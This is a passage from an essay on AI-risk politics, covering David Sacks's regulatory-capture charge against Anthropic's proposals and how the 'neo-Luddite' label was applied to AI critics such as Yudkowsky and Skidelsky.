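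Ronald Bailey had raised the second worry in 2000, when he imagined candlemakers lobbying against electric light, and More mentioned capture in his comment to Wood. Bailey's lobbyists belonged to a dying trade, whereas Sacks was accusing the people with the newest product. Sacks had worked with Thiel at PayPal, but nothing on record ties his argument to the Extropians.

The accusation fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Outside testing and resident evaluators would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which favors the large one. The waiting period would instead hold back whoever has the best model and give competitors time to catch up. But Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself, which suggests that it was watching its rivals.

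Even a proven motive would not settle whether the rule is good. DuPont had substitutes to sell when it supported controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, but the controls were still necessary to protect the ozone layer. The useful part of Sacks's criticism is the warning to check whom each rule burdens.

### Luddites by choice

Most of the people in this story were called Luddites against their will. *The Guardian* used the label without hostility in February 2024. *Robot Wars* (Lamont, 2024), the version in the paper's weekly edition, opens with Yudkowsky, who had inherited a contempt for Luddites as a boy, explaining that everyone we know will soon be dead. Its introduction refers to a "growing band of neo-luddite experts". The original headline, preserved in beSpacific's *Humanity’s remaining timeline*, included the phrase "meet the neo-luddites warning of an AI apocalypse".

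The article was more careful than its headline. It called Yudkowsky a techno-pessimist and contrasted him with neo-luddites, who have more everyday concerns, such as work. One of them said the name meant looking at technology critically and refusing the parts that make people poorer, less skilled or less powerful, which is close to what the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire wanted. The same person blamed the bosses for the picture of Luddites as stupid. Slashdot's *'Luddite' Tech-Skeptics See Bad AI Outcomes for Labor* mentions Nick Hilton, host of the podcast *The Ned Ludd Radio Hour* and one of the article's more optimistic interviewees.

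Unlike most people who have claimed the Luddite name, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky applied it to extinction as well as to wages. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, written after OpenAI's board had briefly fired Sam Altman, Skidelsky (2024) argued that regulation would not be enough. He thought that bringing "neo-Luddism and redistribution" into public debate would give people a vocabulary for resisting the threat.

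People with either of those worries can support the same law, but they disagree about what would count as success. Someone who objects to AI because employers use it to cut pay could accept a powerful system that its workers owned. Yudkowsky would still object to that system because he expects it to kill its owners too. He also still hopes for a superintelligence that people have learned to build safely, which many self-described Luddites would not want.
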